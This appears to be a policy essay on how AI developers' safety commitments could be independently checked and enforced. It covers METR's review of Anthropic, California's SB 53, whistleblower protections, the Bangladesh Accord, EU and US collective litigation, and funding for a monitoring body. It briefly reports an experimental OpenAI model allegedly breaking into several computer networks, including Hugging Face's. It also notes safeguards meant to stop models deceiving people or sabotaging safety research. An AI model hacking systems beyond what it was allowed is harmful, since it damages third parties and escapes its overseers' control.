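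The remaining evidence is mainly an analysis of benchmark scores. The main version gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. On that evidence alone, the pace of progress could have barely increased or nearly tripled. METR's narrower conclusion depends on material that the public cannot check.

Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research could make the danger worse, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would say the same. An official or a second evaluator could read the redacted evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants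 Congress to subpoena the full report.

The terms have been improving. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier METR review of another part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions to that review, which relied only on the company's report. In the later investigation, Anthropic could redact material, but METR could tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions.

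Anthropic still decided what METR could investigate. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. ASCAP's investigator didn't have this problem at Roscoe's, because he could sit in the lounge and listen even if the owner disliked his reports.

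### California's duty to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53 turned some voluntary commitments into legal duties in January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, they must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reason for it. They must not mislead the public about their compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

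The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). A watchdog that finds a breach can complain but can't sue for the penalty, whereas the owners of a song can sue someone who uses it without a license.

The Midas Project made the first prominent complaint under California's new AI safety law within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released the model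 without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release, and its explanation would be more convincing if it had.

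The Midas Project could establish only part of its case from public documents, because OpenAI has the best evidence on whether the model could work independently. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and admits that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

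The case shows that developers have a legal incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because precise promises give the Attorney General something precise to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework and then comply with the new version. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a similar point when he said that SB 53 sets a very low floor.

The fine is also small. Suppose a test would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $5 million in lost sales. If skipping the test counted as one violation, the developer would save $4 million even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. But Roscoe's had to pay many times the price of the licence it had refused to buy. The law probably deters developers more than this example suggests, because the Attorney General might be able to count several violations and bad publicity could cost a developer more than the fine.

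SB 53 does not cover some of the most worrying conduct. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model allegedly broke into several computer networks, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to the incident and that its author, Scott Wiener, considers the omission a mistake. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that fifteen states had jointly demanded answers from the company.

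New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and governments verify the results. They argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set detailed rules now, and that disclosure will produce the evidence for better ones. But they say California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Few people can do this work, and they move between employers. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

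In December 2026 California lawmakers proposed stationing independent auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models, a much stronger form of verification (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). An auditor with a legal right to be there would not have to worry, as METR does, about being invited back.

### Staff who know about a breach

If a developer skips a test, an employee may know months before any auditor arrives. Employees at some developers long had strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

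SB 53 bans contracts that stop certain employees from telling the authorities about serious dangers, as well as retaliation against those who do, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen explains that, to be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is endangering the public or has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who made the report informed about the investigation. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish anonymised annual figures on whistleblowers' reports.

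Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result, may not qualify.

Suppose 20 people know about a breach, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it if the law protects them. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the law protects only four of them, and the other 16 each have a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance falls to 31%. The real chance could be lower, because each person may assume that a colleague will speak up.

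EU law protects a wider range of people, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act breaches. The EU's AI Office also has an anonymous reporting tool, but anonymity offers less protection when only a few people could have known the information. A monitoring body could help by acting only when several employees report the same thing, so that no single person stands out as the source.

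A whistleblower can also be wrong. Someone who sees a test skipped may not know that another team ran it later, and an angry former employee may exaggerate. An auditor with access could check such a tip quickly, but a tracker limited to public documents could do little to check it.

### Factory inspections in Bangladesh

Voluntary promises failed in a similar way in the clothing industry. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Western brands already had codes of conduct and paid auditors to visit their suppliers. Two of the factories at Rana Plaza had been audited under one such code, but the audits did not cover the building's structure.

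Within a month, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories with about two million workers. It worked as follows:

1. Engineers under an independent chief inspector examined each factory. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Accord.
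2. The Accord published its findings for each factory, with a schedule of repairs.
3. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable, for example through loans or larger orders, and stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out.
4. Workers could complain to the Accord and refuse to enter a dangerous building.
5. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result.

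By October 2014 the engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Most factories missed their original deadlines, but by 2019 they had repaired about 90% of the hazards from the first inspections. The unions brought arbitration cases against two brands in 2016 and settled both. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The terms kept both brands' names secret, which weakened the warning to other brands.

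It is harder to say which part of the Accord produced the repairs. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival scheme made up mainly of North American brands, with no union signatories, reported in 2018 that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both schemes used engineers, published results and threatened to cut off factories that refused to cooperate, so these features may have mattered more than arbitration. But the Alliance had to compete with the Accord for public approval, and might have done less without that competition.

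| | Bangladesh Accord | AI developers' commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | Brands and unions together | Mostly the developer |
| Who inspects | Engineers independent of the factory and the brand | The developer, or an evaluator it invites |
| What the public sees | Findings and repair schedules for each factory | Frameworks, safety reports and redacted reviews |
| Who can enforce them | Unions, through arbitration | Under SB 53, only the Attorney General |
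| Cost of refusing | Factories lose their customers, and brands face arbitration | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |

AI developers make their commitments to everyone in general, so the most obvious thing missing is a specific party that can hold them to those commitments. Unions of AI workers or groups of large customers could fill that role by signing contracts with developers and jointly choosing the inspectors.

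Customers would have less power than the clothing brands did. A brand could move its orders to any of hundreds of other factories, but a company that wants one of the best AI models has only a few suppliers. Developers would also probably need a strong reason to sign, since the brands signed only after more than a thousand people had died.

The inspections would also be harder. An engineer can check a column against a building code, but OpenAI can't yet directly measure whether its model can work independently for long periods. The Accord's methods are better suited to simpler promises, such as running a named test before staff use a model or limiting who can copy its weights. Publishing every security weakness would help thieves, but an inspector could still report that a developer had missed an agreed deadline for fixing one.

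## Legal powers and money for a monitoring body

The unions behind the Bangladesh Accord could take a clothing brand to arbitration because the brand had signed a contract with them. ASCAP's members can sue a restaurant that plays their songs without permission, even if it has signed nothing, because copyright law requires that permission. People harmed by an AI system usually have neither a contract nor a comparable legal right, so a body that acts for them needs other legal powers and another source of income.

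### What a law could change

| Task | Music society | Body monitoring AI harm | What a law could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain authority | Members hand over an exclusive right | Victims have separate claims, and many don't know it | Let an approved body sue without asking each victim |
| Detect | An inspector can hear the music | Conversations and decisions are private | Open company records to outsiders |
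| Attribute | Each song has a registered owner | The cause of a harm is often uncertain | Make companies prove that their safeguards work |
| Enforce | Courts award damages without proof of loss | Victims usually have to prove a loss | Set a fixed sum for each violation |
| Pay for itself | Keeps part of the fees every year | Compensation is irregular and belongs to the victims | Impose a levy |

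Legal scholars call a right to refuse a "property rule" and a right only to be paid a "liability rule". Songwriters had a right to refuse, which they could exchange for a society's payments. Most people harmed by AI start with only a right to be paid, and their claim is worth nothing until they prove the harm. But lawmakers can create stronger rights. As Schovsbo points out, music societies are needed only because copyright covers public performance. If the right had ended with the sale of a CD, a radio station could have played the CD without permission.

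The uncertainty in a statistical harm is harder to remove. In the earlier lending example, even the bank's records don't show which 100 of the 300 refusals were due to bias. An investigator with access to the tool could rerun each application with a different ethnicity, but this would miss bias that works through other details, such as the applicant's address. It is also impossible to list every way a chatbot might hurt someone, whereas a performing rights society can list its songs.

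A legislature can partly avoid these problems by requiring something easier to check. If a bank must test its lending tool for bias every year, it breaks the law by skipping the test, and nobody has to work out who was denied a loan because of bias. Such requirements help only with dangers lawmakers have already thought of.

Existing law offers several tools that supply some of what is missing:

| Tool | Who may sue | What they must prove | Who gets the money |
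|---|---|---|---|
| EU representative action for an injunction | An approved organisation | A breach of one of the listed EU laws | No compensation |
| EU representative action for redress | An approved organisation | The breach and whatever else the underlying law requires, usually a loss | Consumers |
| US class action | A victim, on behalf of others | A real injury and enough in common with the others | Class members and their lawyers |
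| Fixed statutory damages | Usually the person whose right the company violated | The violation | That person |
| False Claims Act | Almost anyone who knows of a fraud on the US government | That the company knowingly made a false claim for federal money | The government, with a share for whoever sued |

### Representative actions in the EU

Collective redress is a legal action that a representative or body brings on behalf of many people with similar claims. The EU's main instrument is the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023. Under the text on EUR-Lex, an organisation that wants to sue in another EU country must be non-profit and independent of businesses with a stake in the case, and must have been active in consumer protection for at least 12 months. Governments can set different criteria for domestic cases, and can approve an organisation for a single case.

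An approved organisation can ask a court to stop a practice without naming any victims. It doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. Compensation is harder to win. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to a claim or are included unless they opt out, but those living abroad always have to opt in. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and the loser normally pays the winner's costs.

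The AI Act adds itself to the list of laws these organisations can enforce (European Commission, *Article 110*). The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, but covers little so far because of the delay to the rules for high-risk systems.

The directive also protects only consumers, a category that includes someone refused a car loan but probably not someone refused a job. In *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap*, Nikiforov (2026) argues that EU laws are inconsistent because the AI Act refers to harm to "groups of persons" but leaves collective enforcement to a directive for consumers. An algorithm can even harm a group that it created, such as people it labels likely to default, without the members knowing they belong to it.

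A Dutch case under national law shows how quickly an injunction can work. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gained a photo-editing feature, and people used it to make real people appear undressed. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online abuse, received a surge of reports and thought regulators were moving too slowly. It sent xAI and the social network X a formal notice on 4 February 2026 and sued them later that month.

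xAI said it had made such images impossible. On 9 March, the day its lawyers repeated this in writing, Offlimits used Grok to turn one photo of a real person into a sexualised video. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies had failed to show that their safeguards worked. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) says the ban applies in practice worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live.

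Offlimits won its order only seven weeks after its first letter. It didn't have to show how often Grok failed, because one video was enough to cast doubt on a claim that such videos were impossible. One video would have been far too little evidence to win compensation for everyone in the 3 million images. The case also didn't fund monitoring. Under Dutch law the penalties go to the party that won the order, so Offlimits would collect money only if the order were breached.

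### Class actions in the United States

An American victim can start a class action without government approval, and a lawyer can take the case for a share of the winnings. But companies have several ways to block a class or break it up.

Defendants can argue that some members suffered no real injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, but the agency had sent misleading reports to other businesses about only 1,853 of them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court for the false flags. A monitoring body that discovers false records before anyone uses them might therefore have no case for damages.

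Companies can also require each customer to go to private arbitration alone, which the Supreme Court broadly allowed in 2011. Devin Rose paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, xAI's paid chatbot. Rose alleges that the subscription renewed automatically and could not be cancelled, and that xAI charged for three more months, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). A $90 claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so the case depends on Rose being able to sue on behalf of other subscribers too. In October 2026 a judge refused to send the case to arbitration because xAI's sign-up page did not display its terms clearly enough. Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether the charges were lawful.

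xAI also failed to move a privacy class action to Texas because of inconspicuous terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. These rulings help past customers more than future ones, since a company can redesign a sign-up page in an afternoon.

The members' injuries may also differ too much for a single case. Derek Mobley and four other people over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday's hiring software and almost never got an interview. In May 2025 a federal court let them invite others to join an age discrimination case. The court treated the use of Workday's AI to score and screen applicants as a single alleged policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says that the group could include millions of people, but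 that companies typically ask the court to break up such a group after both sides have exchanged evidence, when the court applies a stricter test.

Under age discrimination law, people have to opt in to a group lawsuit. Anyone who had applied for a job through Workday since September 2020, and was 40 or older at the time, had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. Many rejected applicants don't know that software played any part, so they are unlikely to join.

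Class actions work best when everyone lost money in the same way. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a judge let part of a case over Claude's advertised usage limits go ahead. Subscribers who saw the same advert and paid the same price have similar claims. Claims vary much more among people whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, because each had a different medical history and conversation.

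### Fixed damages

A law can avoid arguments over the size of each loss by setting a sum per violation, as copyright law does for songs. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the state's highest court ruled in 2019 that victims need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. The Illinois law puts people closer to a songwriter's position than most AI law does, because companies need their permission in advance.

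Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from billions of photos on the web, faced a class action under this law. Because the company could not afford a large payment, the settlement a judge approved in March 2025 gave class members a 23% stake in it instead. The stake was worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation, and class members will receive more if the company does well.

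Fixed damages can also be far too high. If a chatbot gave 100 million people an answer with a trivial error, damages of $100 each would come to $10 billion. A law for AI would need to cap the total. Fixed damages would work best for duties that a company has either met or not, such as telling applicants that software assessed them. A duty not to give harmful advice is too vague to carry an automatic penalty.

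Fixed sums could help with the lending tool. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $3,000, so the 100 victims lose $300,000 in total. Under the usual standard of proof, the bank would pay nothing. If it instead paid $1,000 to each of the 300 refused applicants, it would bear the full cost of its bias. This would deter bias well but compensate victims poorly, because they would recover only a third of their losses and 200 other applicants would get money they weren't owed.

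### Rewards for private enforcers

Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the US government can sue in the government's name. The Justice Department then decides whether to take over the case. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The person who sued normally gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25–30% if it doesn't. In the year to September 2024, these suits led to more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under the Act.

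The Act can apply to broken promises that have not yet hurt anyone. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with weak security while claiming to meet security standards. The department's case did not depend on anyone having hacked the machines. The former employee who sued received $1.9 million. A developer that won a federal contract by lying about its safety tests might face a similar suit.

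However, the damages depend on what the government paid. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Triple damages on that price would be $3, too little to deter either company, though penalties would add some thousands of dollars per claim. The Act doesn't cover lies to private customers. It also suits insiders better than an outside monitor, because courts usually dismiss suits based on information that is already public. One federal judge ruled in 2024 that letting private people sue in this way is unconstitutional, although other courts have upheld it.

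California lets workers sue on the state's behalf over breaches of labour law and gives them 35% of the penalties. Under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its safety framework. If private parties could also sue for a 35% share, they would receive at most $350,000 per violation, which might not cover the cost of a contested lawsuit unless the developer had to pay their legal fees.

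### Access to company records

European broadcasters have to report the music they use, but chatbot developers have no general duty to give outsiders their usage data. Courts can order them to disclose it in a lawsuit. In the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A sample that size would contain about 200 examples of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

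Under the Representative Actions Directive, a monitoring body can get a court to order a company to disclose records only after presenting enough "reasonably available evidence" to support its case. Reports from users can supply this initial evidence, except when the harm is hidden.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access, without a lawsuit, to internal data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their work must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or to children. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or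 security weaknesses.

The rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025. The same article covers access to public data, which has already caused disputes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would be a good way to measure a suspected harm on a large platform, but it doesn't cover a bank's lending tool, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a designated service. Researchers receive the data for research, so they couldn't simply pass the files to a monitoring body's lawyers. The body could cite their published findings when asking a court for the underlying records.

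Outside evaluators can run some tests without data from the company, but they need legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours that would shield them from legal action for testing models in good faith. People can also request their own records under EU data protection law and pool them. In 2023, drivers for Uber and Ola won a ruling in Amsterdam that gave them more information about automated decisions. But each driver has to ask separately, and the pooled records leave out people who don't join.

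Privacy limits all of these methods. Removing the name from a conversation does little to protect a user who mentions their job, their town and their divorce. A developer could instead keep the conversations and let the monitor run approved searches that return only totals. The developer might hide any total below ten to protect individuals, but this would also hide harms to very small groups. Measuring bias also requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The AI Act allows developers to use such data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but does not give an outside monitor the same permission.

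### What a monitoring body would have to recover

Suppose a body employs 20 people at $150,000 each and spends $1 million on testing, surveys and secure storage. Its monitoring costs $4 million a year. It also brings four cases a year at $1.5 million each, which makes $10 million in total. If it keeps 15% of the compensation it wins, then

compensation needed = $10 million ÷ 0.15 = about $67 million a year.

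The body would need to win about $67 million a year, $27 million to cover the monitoring and $40 million to cover the lawsuits. If it wins half its cases, each win has to bring in about $33 million. Each win would then have to compensate 1.1 million people at $30 per victim, or about 11,000 at $3,000. If the body kept only 5% of the money it won, it would need to win $200 million a year.

The money would also arrive late. If cases take four years, the body would spend $40 million before it receives anything. Music societies have much steadier income. ASCAP keeps about 10% of the fees it collects each year.

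### How each source of money affects what gets monitored

| Source | What it would take to raise $10 million a year | What the body might neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | 500,000 members at $20 | People who can't or don't join |
| Levy on developers | One cent per user from a chatbot with a billion users | Harms that embarrass the companies paying |
| Share of recoveries | $67 million in compensation at 15% | Harms that are hard to price or prove |
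| Public money | A place in the government's budget | The government's own use of AI |
| Philanthropy | A few large grants | Everyday harms that don't interest donors |

Membership fees make a body accountable to the people it serves, but they encourage free riding. The EU directive lets governments permit a "modest entry fee" for joining a particular case. If each person paid $5, 2 million people a year would have to join to raise $10 million.

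Paying a monitoring body a share of the money it recovers steers it towards lucrative cases. Suppose it can pursue either a $30 overcharge to 2 million subscribers or a false accusation that cost 10,000 tenants $500 each. A 15% share would bring in $9 million from the first case but only $750,000 from the second, half of what it would cost to sue. The body would have a financial reason to choose the subscribers' case, even though the tenants suffered more.

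Outside investors can cover costs until compensation is paid, but they too look for profitable cases. ECIPE's *Cautionary Tale of Mass Litigation* criticises the growing business of funding mass claims in Europe. Under the EU directive, an investor can't fund a case against its own competitor or unduly influence a settlement to consumers' detriment, and the organisation must show the court where its money comes from. These rules prevent one AI developer from secretly paying for a lawsuit against another, but they don't make small claims attractive to investors.

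A defendant can gain influence over an organization funded by its settlement. In a 2009 privacy settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $9.5 million, about $6.5 million of which went to set up a privacy foundation. One of the foundation's three directors was Facebook's head of public policy.

Rights societies could not send inspectors into homes to find people taping songs, so in 1965 Germany put a levy on recording equipment and let the societies distribute the money. A levy on AI developers would likewise give a monitoring body income without a lawsuit. But developers would lobby over the rate, and a body that relied on their goodwill might avoid offending them. If developers paid the body directly, it might not count as independent enough to sue under the EU directive.

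The EU charges large platforms a supervision fee under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a platform that makes no profit pays nothing. Under the same cap, an AI developer that was growing fast but losing money would also pay nothing. A charge based on users or revenue would avoid this.

Public money is better suited to harms that nobody can profit from exposing. The EU directive suggests public funding and lower court fees but doesn't oblige governments to finance cases. Governments can also withdraw their support. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which runs the complaints database on American lenders.

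Donors can move faster than governments and fund work that may fail, but they may have interests of their own. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major funder of AI safety groups, also led Anthropic's first big investment round.

The least bad arrangement is probably a levy set by law for several years at a time, collected by a tax authority and spent on monitoring. Developers could not cut off the money after a critical report, and the body would not have to pursue harms with large recoveries to pay its staff. It would be allowed to spend its share of recoveries only on further lawsuits. It would still need to set aside part of its monitoring budget for harms that bring in no compensation and few complaints, or the loudest and richest victims would get most of its attention.
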